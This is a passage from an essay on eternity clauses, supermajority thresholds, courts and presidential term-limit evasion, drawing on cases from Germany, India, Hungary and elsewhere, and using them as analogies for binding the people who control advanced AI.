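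They also show how a series of amendments could gradually weaken a protected principle. Each amendment had a respectable purpose, such as catching spies or fighting organised crime, and the Court found a reading under which it did no fundamental harm. An AI controller that had promised not to take irreversible steps would probably describe each one it took as a modest exception. Whoever judged the matter would have to decide when the exceptions, taken together, had made the promise meaningless.

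### Repealing the clause first

Article 79(3) is not among the provisions it protects, so it might be bypassed in two steps. Parliament would first delete it by a two-thirds majority, which on a literal reading leaves federalism, dignity and democracy unchanged. A second amendment could then abolish the Länder or elections without breaking any rule. New Zealand has the same gap on a smaller scale. Changing its voting age takes three quarters of the members of parliament or a referendum, but a simple majority could repeal the section that sets this requirement.

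The gap raises an old kind of puzzle about unlimited power. *The Paradox of Omnipotence* (Law 2005) begins with the question whether God can make a stone He cannot lift, and quotes the philosopher Peter Suber's legal version. If a sovereign can make any law at any time, can it make one that limits its own power? The sovereign is not omnipotent in either case, because there is either a law it cannot make or, once it has made that law, a law it cannot repeal.

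The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered by distinguishing two kinds of parliamentary omnipotence. A parliament with *continuing* omnipotence always keeps its full power, so it can never bind its successors. If its omnipotence is *self-embracing*, it can use its power once to reduce that power permanently. Law explains that British courts have treated Parliament's power as continuing. In 2005 he expected them to honour a statute taking Britain out of the European Union, even if it contradicted earlier statutes, and Parliament did legislate for withdrawal after the 2016 referendum.

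Hobbes's sovereign has continuing omnipotence, so its promises to itself are worthless. The German parliament is not omnipotent. On the usual German view, the people hold a *constituent* power to make constitutions and have delegated to parliament only a smaller power to amend the current one. The Federal Constitutional Court took this view in the Lisbon case, holding that the people's representatives have no mandate to change the protected principles. Most German lawyers conclude that parliament cannot delete Article 79(3) either, just as an agent with written authority to spend up to £1,000 cannot raise the limit by crossing out the figure.

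The Danish jurist Alf Ross thought the difficulty affected every amendment clause, including those that forbid nothing. Suppose a constitution can change only by method A, and parliament uses method A to replace that rule with "only by method B". The argument for the new rule starts from the premise that only A can make valid changes and concludes that only B can, but a valid deduction cannot contradict its own premise. Hart replied in 1964 that there is no contradiction, because A is the rule until the day of the change and B is the rule afterwards. But in a 1969 paper, Ross argued that lawyers tacitly rely on a higher, unwritten rule, which parliament cannot amend because it never enacted it: obey the authority set up by the amendment clause until it appoints a successor, then obey the successor, and so on.

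Hart's solution, taken alone, would let the two-step repeal of Article 79(3) succeed, because a protection can be in force at one time and repealed later without contradiction. Under Ross's solution, the outcome depends on the unwritten rule. The repeal works if Germans tacitly accept parliament as the authority on everything, but not if they accept it only within the limits of Article 79(3). Suber concludes more generally in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990) that acceptance settles whether an amendment clause can be used to change itself, which logic can't settle. Legislatures have in fact amended their own amendment clauses, and the results became law because officials and citizens treated them as law.

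Events in Portugal support him. Its 1976 constitution, written after a left-wing revolution, listed principles that every later revision had to respect, including collective ownership of the main means of production. In 1989 parliament removed that item from the list. The two main parties agreed, no body with the power to stop them tried to, and the change stood. Honduras tried to close this gap by having the article that lists its unamendable provisions also protect itself. That rules out the argument that the text allows the list to be amended, but people who are prepared to ignore the list can ignore this added protection too.

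An AI system instructed to enforce limits on its controller also needs an instruction about changes to the rules for amending those limits. Otherwise the controller could have the protection deleted one day and do what it had forbidden the next, without breaking any rule the system enforces.

Germany's Basic Law can also be lawfully replaced. Under Article 146, it ceases to apply on the day that a constitution "freely adopted by the German people" takes effect. Its drafters in 1949 considered it provisional and expected a reunited Germany to write a permanent constitution. At reunification in 1990, Germany instead kept the Basic Law and revised Article 146 without removing it. The article doesn't require a convention, a referendum or a particular majority, so it is unclear exactly what would count as free adoption. Scholars also disagree about whether a new constitution would have to respect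 the principles that Article 79(3) protects. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court left open whether human dignity, freedom and equality bind the people even when they make a new constitution.

Article 146 answers part of Jefferson's complaint about the dead ruling the living, since it lets a later generation replace the Basic Law if it does so openly. But a government that controlled the media and the vote count could stage a referendum on a new constitution and claim that the people had freely adopted it. Most of the protection therefore depends on the word "freely" and on who judges whether it applies. Someone who controlled advanced AI and wanted to end the long reflection could likewise announce that humanity had reached its decision.

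### Clauses without courts, and a court without a clause

Unamendable clauses have become common. In *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017), the Israeli constitutional lawyer Yaniv Roznai found them in 28% of the national constitutions adopted since 1789. The share rose from 17% of those adopted before 1945 to more than half of those adopted since 1989. These clauses can protect any content equally well, and they protect very different things in practice. France's constitution forbids any amendment of the republican form of government, Turkey's protects secularism, Iran's protects the Islamic character of the state, and Morocco's protects the position of the king.

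European courts have treated these clauses differently. In 2009 the Czech Constitutional Court struck down a constitutional act that would have shortened one parliament's term to bring about an early election, ruling that parliament had made a one-off decision in the form of a constitutional change and bypassed the regular procedure. In 2008 the Turkish Constitutional Court annulled amendments meant to let women wear headscarves at universities, because it thought they undermined secularism. The French Constitutional Council decided in 2003 that it had no power to review constitutional amendments. France therefore has an eternity clause that no court enforces, and it depends on its politicians and voters to keep the republic.

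India's constitution, by contrast, contains no unamendable clause, and parliament can change most of it by a two-thirds vote of those present in each house. In *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973), the Supreme Court nevertheless decided, by seven votes to six, that parliament may not destroy the constitution's "basic structure". The judges reasoned that a power to amend a constitution does not include a power to replace it. They drew partly on the work of Dietrich Conrad, a German scholar who had lectured in India on implied limits to amendment with the collapse of the Weimar Republic in mind. They did not fully list what the basic structure includes, but their examples included democracy, secularism, federalism and the separation of powers.

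Indian judges have used their doctrine far more aggressively than German judges have used Article 79(3). In 1975 they struck down part of an amendment that shielded Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's disputed election from judicial review. Her government then passed an amendment barring courts from questioning any amendment on any ground, which the judges struck down in 1980. In 2015 they rejected an amendment that would have given politicians a share in choosing judges. The last case shows a drawback of letting a court decide what is protected, since the judges were deciding how much influence to keep for themselves.

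In these countries, the wording of a clause seems to have mattered less than whether some body was willing to apply it and others were willing to obey. The comparison is rough, because India's governments have attempted things that Germany's have not. But if an AI controller's promise copied the text of Article 79(3) and provided no one to apply it, it would resemble the French arrangement without an electorate to hold the controller to it.

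### A guarantee offered to prevent a war

The United States Constitution of 1787 contained an unamendable clause with an expiry date. Until 1808, no amendment could allow Congress to ban the import of slaves. The clause held for its twenty years, and Congress banned the trade from the first day it could. Of the clauses in this section, it looks most like a promise to decide later, since it blocked one change for a fixed time and then allowed it. But it did not depend on any single ruler's restraint, because the states that wanted the delay had votes in Congress throughout those years. Enslaved people, who had no part in making the agreement, bore the harm it caused.

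In 1861 Congress tried a permanent version. Seven slave states had already announced they were leaving the Union, and others were considering it. An amendment named after the congressman Thomas Corwin would have forbidden any future amendment giving Congress power to abolish or interfere with slavery within a state. Both houses passed it with two-thirds majorities. Abraham Lincoln said in his inaugural address on 4 March that he had no objection to making such a guarantee "express, and irrevocable". The Civil War began at Fort Sumter on 12 April. Only a few states ever ratified the amendment, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery throughout the country.

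The Corwin amendment is weak evidence about how such clauses perform, because it never came into force and was proposed after the first states had seceded. The dispute was also about more than abolition within the slave states, since Lincoln's party wanted to keep slavery out of the western territories. But even if ratified, the guarantee would have depended on the willingness of the Union to honour it, and the slave states feared being permanently outvoted in that Union. Like Article 79(3), the proposed text did not protect itself against repeal. Seceding with an army seemed safer to them than relying on the guarantee. An AI controller's rivals would likewise worry that its guarantees depended on its willingness to honour them.

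### Denying a breach the name of law

The Enabling Act let Hitler's government present a seizure of power as a lawful change. Judges and civil servants who might have hesitated to follow a coup could tell themselves that parliament had voted by the required majority. Article 79(3) removes that excuse. A German government that abolished elections could not make the change legal even with every vote in both chambers, and the Court could say so in a public ruling that police officers and tax officials would understand. Officials could lawfully refuse orders to carry out the change, and could expect to be held accountable for obeying them if the government later fell.

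An unamendable clause matters only if enough people act on it. It can establish which orders are unlawful, but it provides no force to stop them, and a government whose soldiers obey regardless loses little by breaking the law. If a controller's orders go to machines, somebody who could still refuse would have to know that the orders were illegal, whether engineers, rivals or the AI systems themselves.

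## Supermajority rules: how thresholds bind and how they are evaded

A supermajority rule permits a change when a set share of voters, above half, agrees to it. If the promise is to decide later, this rule has an advantage over an eternity clause, because people who had finished their long reflection could lawfully act on the result. Until then, a large enough minority can keep the arrangement by refusing to vote for a change.

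### The blocking minority

If a proposal needs the votes of *S* members out of *n*, any *n* − *S* + 1 of them can defeat it. In a parliament of 300 with a two-thirds rule, *S* is 200, so 101 members form a blocking minority. A three-quarters rule reduces that number to 76, and a unanimity rule reduces it to one.

The effect of a supermajority rule also depends on whether the threshold is a share of all members or only of those who vote. If a proposal needs two thirds of all members, an absence has the same effect as a vote against it. Under a rule of two thirds of those voting, opponents who stay away lower the number of votes needed. In a parliament of 300, a boycott by 60 opponents lowers it from 200 to 160 if everyone else votes.

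An amendment to the United States Constitution normally needs two thirds of each house of Congress and then the approval of 38 of the 50 states, so any thirteen states can block it. The thirteen least populous states contain between 4 and 5% of the population, and bare majorities of their residents would be little more than 2%. According to Law & Liberty's *Scalia and Ginsburg on Constitutional Amendments*, Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia did a similar calculation, arrived at less than 2%, and said that amending "ought to be hard, but not that hard". A real blocking minority is usually much larger, because so small a group would have to live in exactly the right states and agree with one another.

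A government ten votes short of a supermajority needs to win over only the ten opponents who are easiest to persuade, frighten or bribe. A controller of advanced AI might have a great deal to offer them, so its promise would be safer if the blocking minority had more members than it needed to block a change.

### When too few people want a different rule

A threshold can also last because hardly anyone wants to change it. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson 2000, final version published 2004) examines which voting rules a society would keep. In its model, a constitution is a pair of numbers (*s*, *S*). An ordinary proposal passes if at least *s* of the *n* voters support it, and a proposal to change *s* passes if at least *S* do. The constitution is *self-stable* if, for every alternative to *s*, fewer than *S* voters prefer the alternative.

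Each voter in the model chooses between thresholds knowing only the probability that she will favour change when a proposal comes up. She scores 1 if her side wins that vote and 0 if it loses, and she prefers the threshold that gives her the highest expected score. That threshold is the smallest number *k* such that, if exactly *k* people supported a change, she would probably be one of them.

In one example, five of sixteen voters are cautious, each with a 1% chance of favouring any given change, and eleven are reformers, each with a 99% chance. If five people support a proposal, they are almost certainly all reformers, but each reformer has only about a 5 in 11 chance of being among them. If six people support it, her chance rises above half, to about 6 in 11. The reformers therefore want a threshold of six, and by the same reasoning the cautious voters want fourteen.

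Suppose this society passes ordinary proposals by simple majority (nine votes) and requires two thirds (eleven votes) to change that rule. All eleven reformers prefer a threshold of six votes to one of nine, and they have just enough votes to adopt it. They can get around the two-thirds requirement without breaking any rules, though a twelve-vote requirement would have stopped them.

Barbera and Jackson prove more generally that if all voters are equally likely to favour change, they all prefer simple majority, even in a very conservative society, because each expects to be on the larger side more often than not. They also prove that using simple majority for ordinary business and requiring unanimity to change that rule is self-stable in every society, since somebody always objects to raising the threshold and somebody to lowering it. If changing the rule requires two-thirds instead, simple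 majority survives as long as more than a third of voters oppose raising the threshold and more than a third oppose lowering it.

In the model, these rules need no outside enforcer, but only because everyone is assumed to respect the result of a vote. The model also requires voters with different interests. If the only voter is a single controller, *n* is 1 and the controller can meet any threshold by changing its mind, so it is back in the position of Hobbes's sovereign.

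### Changing the members

Barbera and Jackson acknowledge that they assume a fixed set of voters. Governments often try to change that set. Suppose a council of nine must approve, by a two-thirds vote, any irreversible step that the controller of an AI system wants to take. Five members always side with the controller and four always refuse, so the controller is one vote short of the required six. It can make up the difference in three ways.

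| Council | Votes needed | Votes the controller has |
|---|---|---|
| Original nine members | 6 | 5 |
| Three loyal seats added (twelve members) | 8 | 8 |
| Two opponents excluded (seven members) | 5 | 5 |
| One opponent replaced by a loyal member (nine members) | 6 | 6 |

A bloc of *b* members in a body of *n* can reach two thirds by adding 2*n* − 3*b* loyal members or by excluding half that many opponents, rounded up. If a simple majority can decide who the members are, it can get around the two-thirds rule by changing the membership first. If AI systems could hold seats, someone able to copy them could add members within minutes.

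The Nazi government excluded opponents before the vote on the Enabling Act in March 1933. Under the Weimar Constitution, an amendment required two thirds of the Reichstag's members to be present and two thirds of those present to vote for it. The Nazis and their nationalist allies had 340 of the 647 seats, 92 short of the 432 votes they would have needed in a full chamber. But all 81 Communist deputies were in custody, in hiding or abroad, as were 26 of the 120 Social Democrats. With 540 deputies left, the government needed 360 votes and was 20 short.

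A boycott could have left too few deputies for a valid vote, so the Reichstag changed its procedure to let its president, Hermann Göring, count deputies who stayed away without permission as present. On 23 March, with stormtroopers in the building, 444 deputies voted for the Enabling Act and the 94 Social Democrats present voted against it.

The 444 votes for the Act would have met the two-thirds threshold even if all 647 members had been counted, so the exclusions alone do not explain its passage. Many of those votes came from the Catholic Centre Party, after Hitler had both threatened it and made it promises. The exclusions did help the government beforehand by reducing the number of outsiders it had to win over. Article 79(3), the later German response, limits what a two-thirds majority may do and leaves who gets to vote to other rules.

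In March 2025 German politicians used the outgoing Bundestag to amend the constitution. The Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens wanted to loosen the "debt brake", a constitutional limit on government borrowing. In the election of 23 February they had won 413 of the 630 seats in the next Bundestag, seven short of two thirds. The far-right AfD and the Left party had won 216, enough to block an amendment. The AfD wanted to keep the debt brake, while the Left wanted to abolish it but opposed unlimited borrowing for defence.

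The old Bundestag kept its powers until the new one met on 25 March. On 18 March it passed the amendment by 512 votes to 206, with 489 needed, and the Federal Constitutional Court refused urgent requests to stop the vote. The process was lawful and nobody was wrongly deprived of a seat, but voters had already elected a blocking minority, and the outgoing members acted a week before it took its seats. A controller who knew that new partners were about to gain a veto would have the same reason to act first.

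### Going round the threshold

Politicians can also evade a threshold without changing the membership, by using a procedure with a lower one. *The rise and fall of constitutionalism in Hungary* (2018) describes a rule that Hungary added to its constitution in the mid-1990s, requiring a four-fifths majority (309 of the 386 members of parliament) for decisions on preparing a new constitution. In the 2010 election, Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz and its Christian Democratic ally won 263 seats, well short of four fifths but more than the 258 needed to amend the existing constitution. The four-fifths rule had no special protection against amendment, so the government repealed it that summer with a two-thirds vote.

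Kovács and Tóth, in *Hungary's Constitutional Transformation*, count ten changes to Hungary's constitution within half a year. In April 2011 parliament approved a new one by 262 votes to 44. According to D&T's *New constitution passed* (2011), the Socialists and the green party LMP boycotted both the drafting and the vote.

Barbera and Jackson give a milder example, a California arrangement they call "inherently unstable". Local school bonds needed two thirds of the vote, but a simple majority of voters statewide could change that requirement. In 2000 they lowered it to 55%. The measure passed with 53.4% of the vote, which would have met neither the old threshold nor the new one.

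Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 had a comparable gap. Unless the government lost a vote of confidence, an early election needed the votes of two thirds of all members of the House of Commons, or 434 of 650. Boris Johnson asked for one three times in September and October 2019 and never got more than 299 votes. His government then introduced a short bill that set the election for 12 December. The bill needed only a majority of those voting, and it could override the 2011 Act because that Act could not bind a later Parliament.

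The bill passed the Commons on 29 October by 438 votes to 20, a majority of more than two thirds of all members. The Labour Party, whose abstentions had defeated the earlier motions, voted in favour, saying that the European Union's extension of the Brexit deadline had removed its objection. But two smaller opposition parties had already signalled support for such a bill, so Labour could probably no longer have used the two-thirds rule to prevent the election.

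Both governments found a way to change or override the rule with fewer votes than the rule itself required. If the head of an AI company could order its systems retrained on his own authority, he could get around a council's two-thirds rule without any votes.

### Hungary since the 2026 election

Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to make its decisions hard for later governments to reverse. *Disabling the constitution* (2012) describes the party as "entrenching their power, their policies and their people". *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (Gizińska, 2026) reports that the constitution came to require "cardinal laws", which only a two-thirds majority can pass or change, in about 35 areas, including family policy and taxation. Fidesz also gave the heads of courts and oversight bodies long terms so that they would stay in office if Fidesz lost an election.

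Péter Magyar's party Tisza defeated Fidesz in April 2026, winning 141 of 199 seats with 53% of the vote, according to ConstitutionNet's *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy*. A two-thirds majority requires 133 seats. With nine fewer seats, Tisza would still have had a comfortable majority, but it could not have amended Fidesz's cardinal laws or removed its appointees.

Tisza owed its supermajority partly to an electoral system that greatly favours the winner. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, points out that Fidesz won 67.8% of the seats with 54% of the vote in 2022, and that the two parties' results were almost reversed four years later. Both Fidesz and its opponents could therefore reach the two-thirds threshold in parliament with the support of little more than half the voters.

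On 13 July Hungary's parliament passed the constitution's seventeenth amendment. AP's *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026) reports the vote as 139 to 6, with Fidesz absent. The amendment ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected in 2024. CMS's *Hungary's parliament passes amendment of the constitution* (2026) reports that it also restored a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which removed four of the fifteen, including the court's president. Pensions and parts of the rules on the central bank and freedom of information no longer need cardinal laws.

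The amendment also took away the Fiscal Council's veto over the state budget. According to Gizińska, the government saw a danger that Fidesz appointees on the three-member council could block the budget. If parliament had not adopted one by the end of March, the president could have dissolved parliament, so a few officials from the old regime might have brought down a government with 141 seats.

Sulyok could have obstructed the amendment by refusing to sign it, but he signed on 18 July. Xinhua's *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate* (2026) quotes him as saying he had "no constitutional means of acting against this amendment". In August parliament voted 140 to 6 to replace him with András Baka, a former chief justice whom Orbán's government had removed before his term ended (AP, 2026).

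Many opponents of Fidesz's system disliked how Tisza went about removing it. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary rushed constitutional changes undermine rule of law* (2026) notes that the constitution already allowed parliament to impeach the president before the Constitutional Court, and that the government gave the public five days to comment on the amendment. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (2026), Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, lawyers at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, accept that a new government may sometimes remove the "veto players" its predecessor installed. But they wanted a longer debate and proper reasons. They also wanted a consistent test that would have removed every judge Fidesz had chosen without the opposition, since the age limit applied to only some of them.

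Critics object most strongly to a new rule that bars anyone who has served twelve years in parliament from standing again. Gizińska reports that it will exclude 22 of Fidesz's 52 current members at the next election. Fidesz can nominate other people for those seats, so the rule is less severe than the exclusions of 1933, but it still lets a supermajority decide who may sit in opposition. In October Fidesz complained about the rule to a delegation from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional experts, according to Origo's *Súlyos alkotmányossági aggályokat fogalmazott meg a Fidesz a Tisza-kormány intézkedései miatt* (2026).

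Tisza has begun to entrench measures of its own. CMS reports that the amendment gives constitutional status to a new office for recovering stolen public assets, whose leaders parliament will elect by a two-thirds vote for six-year terms, and that a cardinal law will set out the details. Magyar calls the amendment a temporary measure and plans to put a new constitution to a referendum in 2027, according to TASS's *Magyar announces start of drafting new Hungarian constitution*.

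Sixteen years of entrenchment by Fidesz thus gave way about three months after an election. The entrenchment still had some value to the party, since it would have survived a narrower Tisza victory, but it protected Fidesz's work only against governments without the supermajority Fidesz had held.

### Whether difficult procedures prevent amendments

Across countries, a high threshold is not a very good predictor of few amendments. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* cites a ranking in which Germany, Japan, Australia, Switzerland, the United States and others tie for most difficult. Yet Germany amends its constitution often, while Japan has never amended the one that took effect in 1947.

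*Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (Ginsburg and Melton 2014) identifies problems with existing measures of amendment difficulty, then compares how well formal procedures and "amendment culture", a society's shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable, predict how often countries amend their constitutions. Because past attitudes were not surveyed, the paper estimates culture from the rate at which a country amended its previous constitution. It finds that this rate predicts amendments better than the formal procedure does. The United States scores zero on this measure because it never amended its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, and it has amended the present one only 27 times in more than two centuries.

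Countries that replace their constitution often carry over the old amendment procedure, so the amendment rate under the old constitution may partly reflect that procedure as well as people's attitudes. Tarabar and Young (2021) instead used scores for national culture in general. They found more amendments in individualistic and long-term-oriented societies, and fewer where people dislike uncertainty. These scores avoid this problem but measure attitudes to amendment only indirectly.

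Thresholds can make a difference, as Hungary's 133 seats plainly did, and neither approach shows otherwise. But the findings suggest that the size of a threshold is a poor guide to how often people will reach it. Germany's large parties have usually been able to agree on amendments, so a two-thirds majority was seldom hard to reach. The first agreement to restrain those who control advanced AI would have no predecessor, so its signatories could not count on an inherited reluctance to change it.

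A constitutional rule can also end without being amended. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) examines more than 900 constitutions written since 1789. It uses survival analysis, a statistical method also used to study how long patients live, to find which features and outside events went with a longer life. In *Made to Be Broken*, an interview in The Sun, the constitutional lawyer Richard Albert gives the book's average lifespans as 19 years worldwide and 43 years in democracies. The worldwide average includes constitutions that lasted only a month or a year. Coincidentally, Thomas Jefferson proposed in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, his estimate of the length of a generation.

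The study found that constitutions lasted longer when they were easier to amend, when more groups had taken part in making them and when they were more detailed. A very rigid constitution may lead people to replace the whole text instead of amending it. The direction of causation is uncertain, because peaceful countries may be more willing to adopt flexible rules. The averages also understate how long particular rules survive, since a new constitution often copies much of the old one. Even so, 43 years is much shorter than the centuries Ord suggests for a long reflection.

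### Bad rules behind the same threshold

A supermajority rule can let a minority preserve a harmful rule as easily as a promise. In 1969 the United States House of Representatives voted 338 to 70 to abolish the Electoral College, the body of state electors that formally chooses the president, and elect presidents by popular vote. In the Senate, supporters needed two thirds of those voting just to end debate. The vote was 54 to 36, six short of the threshold. The proposal failed, and two candidates have since been elected president with fewer popular votes than an opponent.

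When people cannot realistically amend a constitution, they fight over its meaning instead. Law & Liberty's *The Price of an Unchanging Constitution* argues that disputes over what the original text allows, such as whether Congress may require people to buy health insurance, would matter much less if Americans could easily amend it. Because they can't, judges decide many questions that a legislature or electorate would otherwise settle.

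Poland's parliament shows how dangerous a small blocking minority can be. From 1652 a single deputy could end a session by objecting, which also cancelled everything the session had passed. Foreign governments learned to stop a tax or a larger army by bribing one deputy, and Russia and Prussia promised each other to keep the rule in place. The Poles abolished it in 1791. Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves.

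A supermajority rule for ending a long reflection would carry the same risk. Suppose a coalition of states agrees that three quarters of its members must approve any final settlement, and that until then the states with the most capable AI systems keep control of them. Those states might come to like the interim arrangement, and they could prolong it indefinitely with just over a quarter of the votes. The coalition could instead make the arrangement lapse on a fixed date unless three quarters vote to renew it. But then a blocking minority could end the arrangement's ban on irreversible steps by refusing to renew it. The coalition would therefore probably want the leading states' privileges to expire and the ban to stay.

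## Courts as enforcers, and the record of presidential term limits

Constitutions usually leave judges to decide whether a ruler has broken an unamendable clause or evaded a supermajority rule. Judges command no soldiers and collect no taxes, so they rely on others to bring cases and carry out their decisions.

### From a breach to an obeyed judgment

Judicial enforcement starts with a breach that other people can recognise. When a president keeps giving orders after his last term ends, everyone can see the breach. But lawyers can argue for years about whether a president who cuts the courts' budget by a tenth has violated a constitutional duty to respect their independence. An AI controller's promise to take no irreversible steps would be similarly vague, because people might not agree that a step was irreversible until they had tried to reverse it.

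Somebody then has to bring a case, since most courts cannot open one themselves. A person has *standing* if the law entitles her to make the complaint. Governments can keep a breach out of court by denying standing to the people harmed, or by refusing to let anyone sue them. Law describes how American states blocked suits by their creditors. In 1793 the Supreme Court let a citizen of South Carolina sue Georgia over goods supplied during the Revolutionary War, and the states quickly secured a constitutional amendment that closed the federal courts to such suits. After the Civil War, Louisiana and North Carolina amended their own constitutions to forbid full repayment of some of their bonds. Bondholders signed their claims over to New York and New Hampshire, which sued for them and lost. In 1890 the Supreme Court ruled that citizens could not sue their own state in federal court either.

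Even when judges hear a case, they may not rule against a ruler who appointed them or whom they fear. In 2015 Burundi's Constitutional Court accepted President Pierre Nkurunziza's argument that his first term did not count toward the term limit because parliament, not the voters, had elected him. The court's vice-president fled to Rwanda and said that the judges had received death threats. Judges can also avoid a dangerous case by declaring it a political question outside their competence.

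Finally, the officials who command force have to obey the ruling. John Jay, the first Chief Justice of the United States, pointed out that federal judges could count on the executive to help them against a state, but he wrote that "there is no power which the Courts can call to their aid" against the federal government. President Eisenhower sent troops to Little Rock in 1957 to enforce school desegregation against the governor of Arkansas, but nobody could have sent troops to enforce a ruling against Eisenhower. Judges who defy a government also risk retaliation, since politicians can cut a court's funds, narrow its jurisdiction, impeach its members or add new ones.

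If each of the four steps had an 80% chance of working, independently of the others, the whole process would work only about 41% of the time. A ruler who wants to get away with a breach can also interfere deliberately, and he has to make only one step fail.

### How judges without force can make a promise believable

A government may still want judges to restrain it. Law distinguishes an *effective* commitment, which restrains whoever makes it, from a *persuasive* one, which works as long as others believe it is effective. A dieter needs an effective commitment, but a persuasive one is enough for a borrower to get a loan. In the eighteenth century Robert Walpole created a fund to pay off Britain's national debt, which reassured the public even though politicians often raided it for other purposes. An AI controller's promise to its rivals might likewise be persuasive without being effective.

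According to Law, a government can also commit itself too little or too much. *Undercommitment* means that others don't trust its promises enough to act on them. *Overcommitment* means that a promise leaves it trapped when circumstances change, and fear of this may stop it from promising anything. Law draws an analogy to a country that forbids divorce and imprisons adulterers, where marriage vows would be very believable but fewer people might want to take them.

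He illustrates both dangers with two decisions of the United States Supreme Court. In 1819 New Hampshire was trying to take over Dartmouth College, a private foundation with a charter from the British Crown. The Court treated the charter as a contract that the state could not rewrite. The ruling helped the states, which had little money but could now offer charters that investors in roads and canals would trust. Later, the old charters threatened to get in the way of railways.

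Massachusetts chartered a toll bridge between Boston and Charlestown, and later chartered a second bridge 260 feet away, which would become free to cross once its builders had recovered their investment. The owners of the first bridge claimed that their charter implied a monopoly, and the US Supreme Court decided the case in 1837. If the Court agreed with them, turnpike and canal companies could block the railways, but if it let the state break a clear promise, nobody would trust the state's next one. Chief Justice Roger Taney held that judges should read an ambiguous grant in the state's favour. The first charter did not mention a monopoly, so the owners had none, and future investors could protect themselves by getting one in writing. Justice Joseph Story dissented because he thought no one would risk money on a bridge if its success only encouraged the state to take away the profits.

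Someone drafting limits for the people who control an advanced AI would face the same choice. If the limits forbade every irreversible step, even one needed to stop a catastrophe, the controllers might refuse to accept them or might break them in the first emergency. If a tribunal could grant exceptions, the controllers would have a strong incentive to ask for them often. The legal answer for governments is that courts should release them from their commitments only rarely, because each release makes their later promises less credible.

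Judges can make a government's promises more credible even when they cannot enforce their rulings. The Court of Claims heard claims for money against the American federal government, but only Congress could release the funds to pay them. In 1962 the Supreme Court observed that Congress had refused to pay only fifteen times in seventy years. Law thinks that the court made the government's promises more reliable than this record alone would have. Congress had good reason not to defy respected judges, because doing so would have damaged a judiciary that settles many other disputes at little cost to the state. Judges also dislike giving orders that others will ignore, so their willingness to hear these claims showed investors that they expected Congress to pay.

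Law compares obedience to judges with the acceptance of paper money. A shopkeeper takes a banknote because she expects other people to take it from her, and an official obeys a judgment partly because he expects his colleagues to obey it. If officials see others ignore the court and go unpunished, they may stop obeying too. Judges therefore tend to choose cases they can win, and a court that is always obeyed may have demanded very little. Such a court is weakest against a ruler who plans to stay in office for life and can settle disputes by decree, because he has much less use for a respected judiciary than Congress had.

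### Term limits as a test

Term limits are a good test of courts because they restrain the most powerful person in a country on a date that everyone knows years ahead. Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins (2011), in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, describe them as precommitments that limit a political community's own ability to keep a popular leader. They are also unusually clear, and Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, contrast them with vaguer rules such as the Chinese constitution's guarantee of free speech, which the government routinely violates without amending it. But when Xi Jinping wanted the option of remaining president after 2023, the Communist Party had the constitution amended, and 2,958 of 2,964 delegates voted in favour.

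The same study covers 234 occasions in 106 countries, from 2000 to August 2018, when a president reached the end of the permitted time in office. The researchers counted an attempt to evade the limit if someone took a formal step, such as starting an amendment or a court case. They judged less formal efforts by whether the president took concrete steps and whether there was unrest. They counted Frederick Chiluba of Zambia, although he dropped his bill the day before it was due in parliament. They left out Cristina Fernández de Kirchner of Argentina because the idea of evading the limit came from her supporters and she did not act on it.

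Versteeg and colleagues found sixty attempts by presidents to stay past their term limits, of which forty succeeded. They estimate that about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term tried, or about half outside the strongest democracies. Sixty out of 234 is closer to a quarter, so the third must refer to a smaller group. Each of these presidents found a procedure that made staying look lawful, and none ignored the constitution outright.

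| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Have judges reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

The best-known example of an outgoing president controlling his successor is in Russia, where Dmitry Medvedev held the presidency from 2008 to 2012 while Vladimir Putin kept most of the power as prime minister. Most outgoing presidents who tried this strategy could not control their successors. Asking judges to reinterpret the term limit worked much better. It failed only once, because of a regional court that the president did not control.

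Judges often helped presidents evade term limits in other cases too, for instance by agreeing that a new constitution had reset the count of terms served. Versteeg and colleagues found that courts played some part in 30% of the successful evasions. Because a presidential term limit is among the plainest rules in any constitution, this suggests that careful drafting will not reliably keep judges from interpreting a rule away.

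### What stopped the presidents who failed

Fifteen attempts to amend the constitution failed. Versteeg and colleagues attribute twelve of these failures to popular resistance and two, in Zambia and Nigeria, to the president's own party. Judges stopped only one, in Colombia.

In Paraguay in 2017, President Horacio Cartes had a majority in Congress and the support of two former presidents who also wanted to run again. The Senate approved his amendment to allow re-election. Protesters then set fire to the Congress building, and one of them died in the riots. A few weeks later, Cartes gave up the plan in a letter to the Archbishop of Asunción, whose church had opposed it. In Burkina Faso in 2014, tens of thousands of people demonstrated against another term for Blaise Compaoré, who had ruled for 27 years. They burned down the parliament, and the army made him resign.

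As president of Malawi, Bakili Muluzi bribed politicians, set his party's youth militia on opponents and in 2002 came within three votes of the two-thirds majority he needed to change the term limit. Students, clergy, business leaders and foreign donors joined the opposition, and his next proposal never got out of committee. He had banned some public gatherings, but a judge struck down the ban. Judges can therefore help enforce a term limit without ruling on it, by protecting the people who are trying to enforce it.

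The rule's clarity also helps protesters. An attempt to stay in office gives students, trade unions and churches the same grievance at the same time, though they may agree on little else. Rulers also struggle to predict such a movement because people who fear the government pretend to support it, which the economist Timur Kuran calls *preference falsification*. A small protest can then suddenly reveal how many others wanted to join. Versteeg and colleagues conclude that opponents of an overstaying president should build a broad movement rather than trust the courts.

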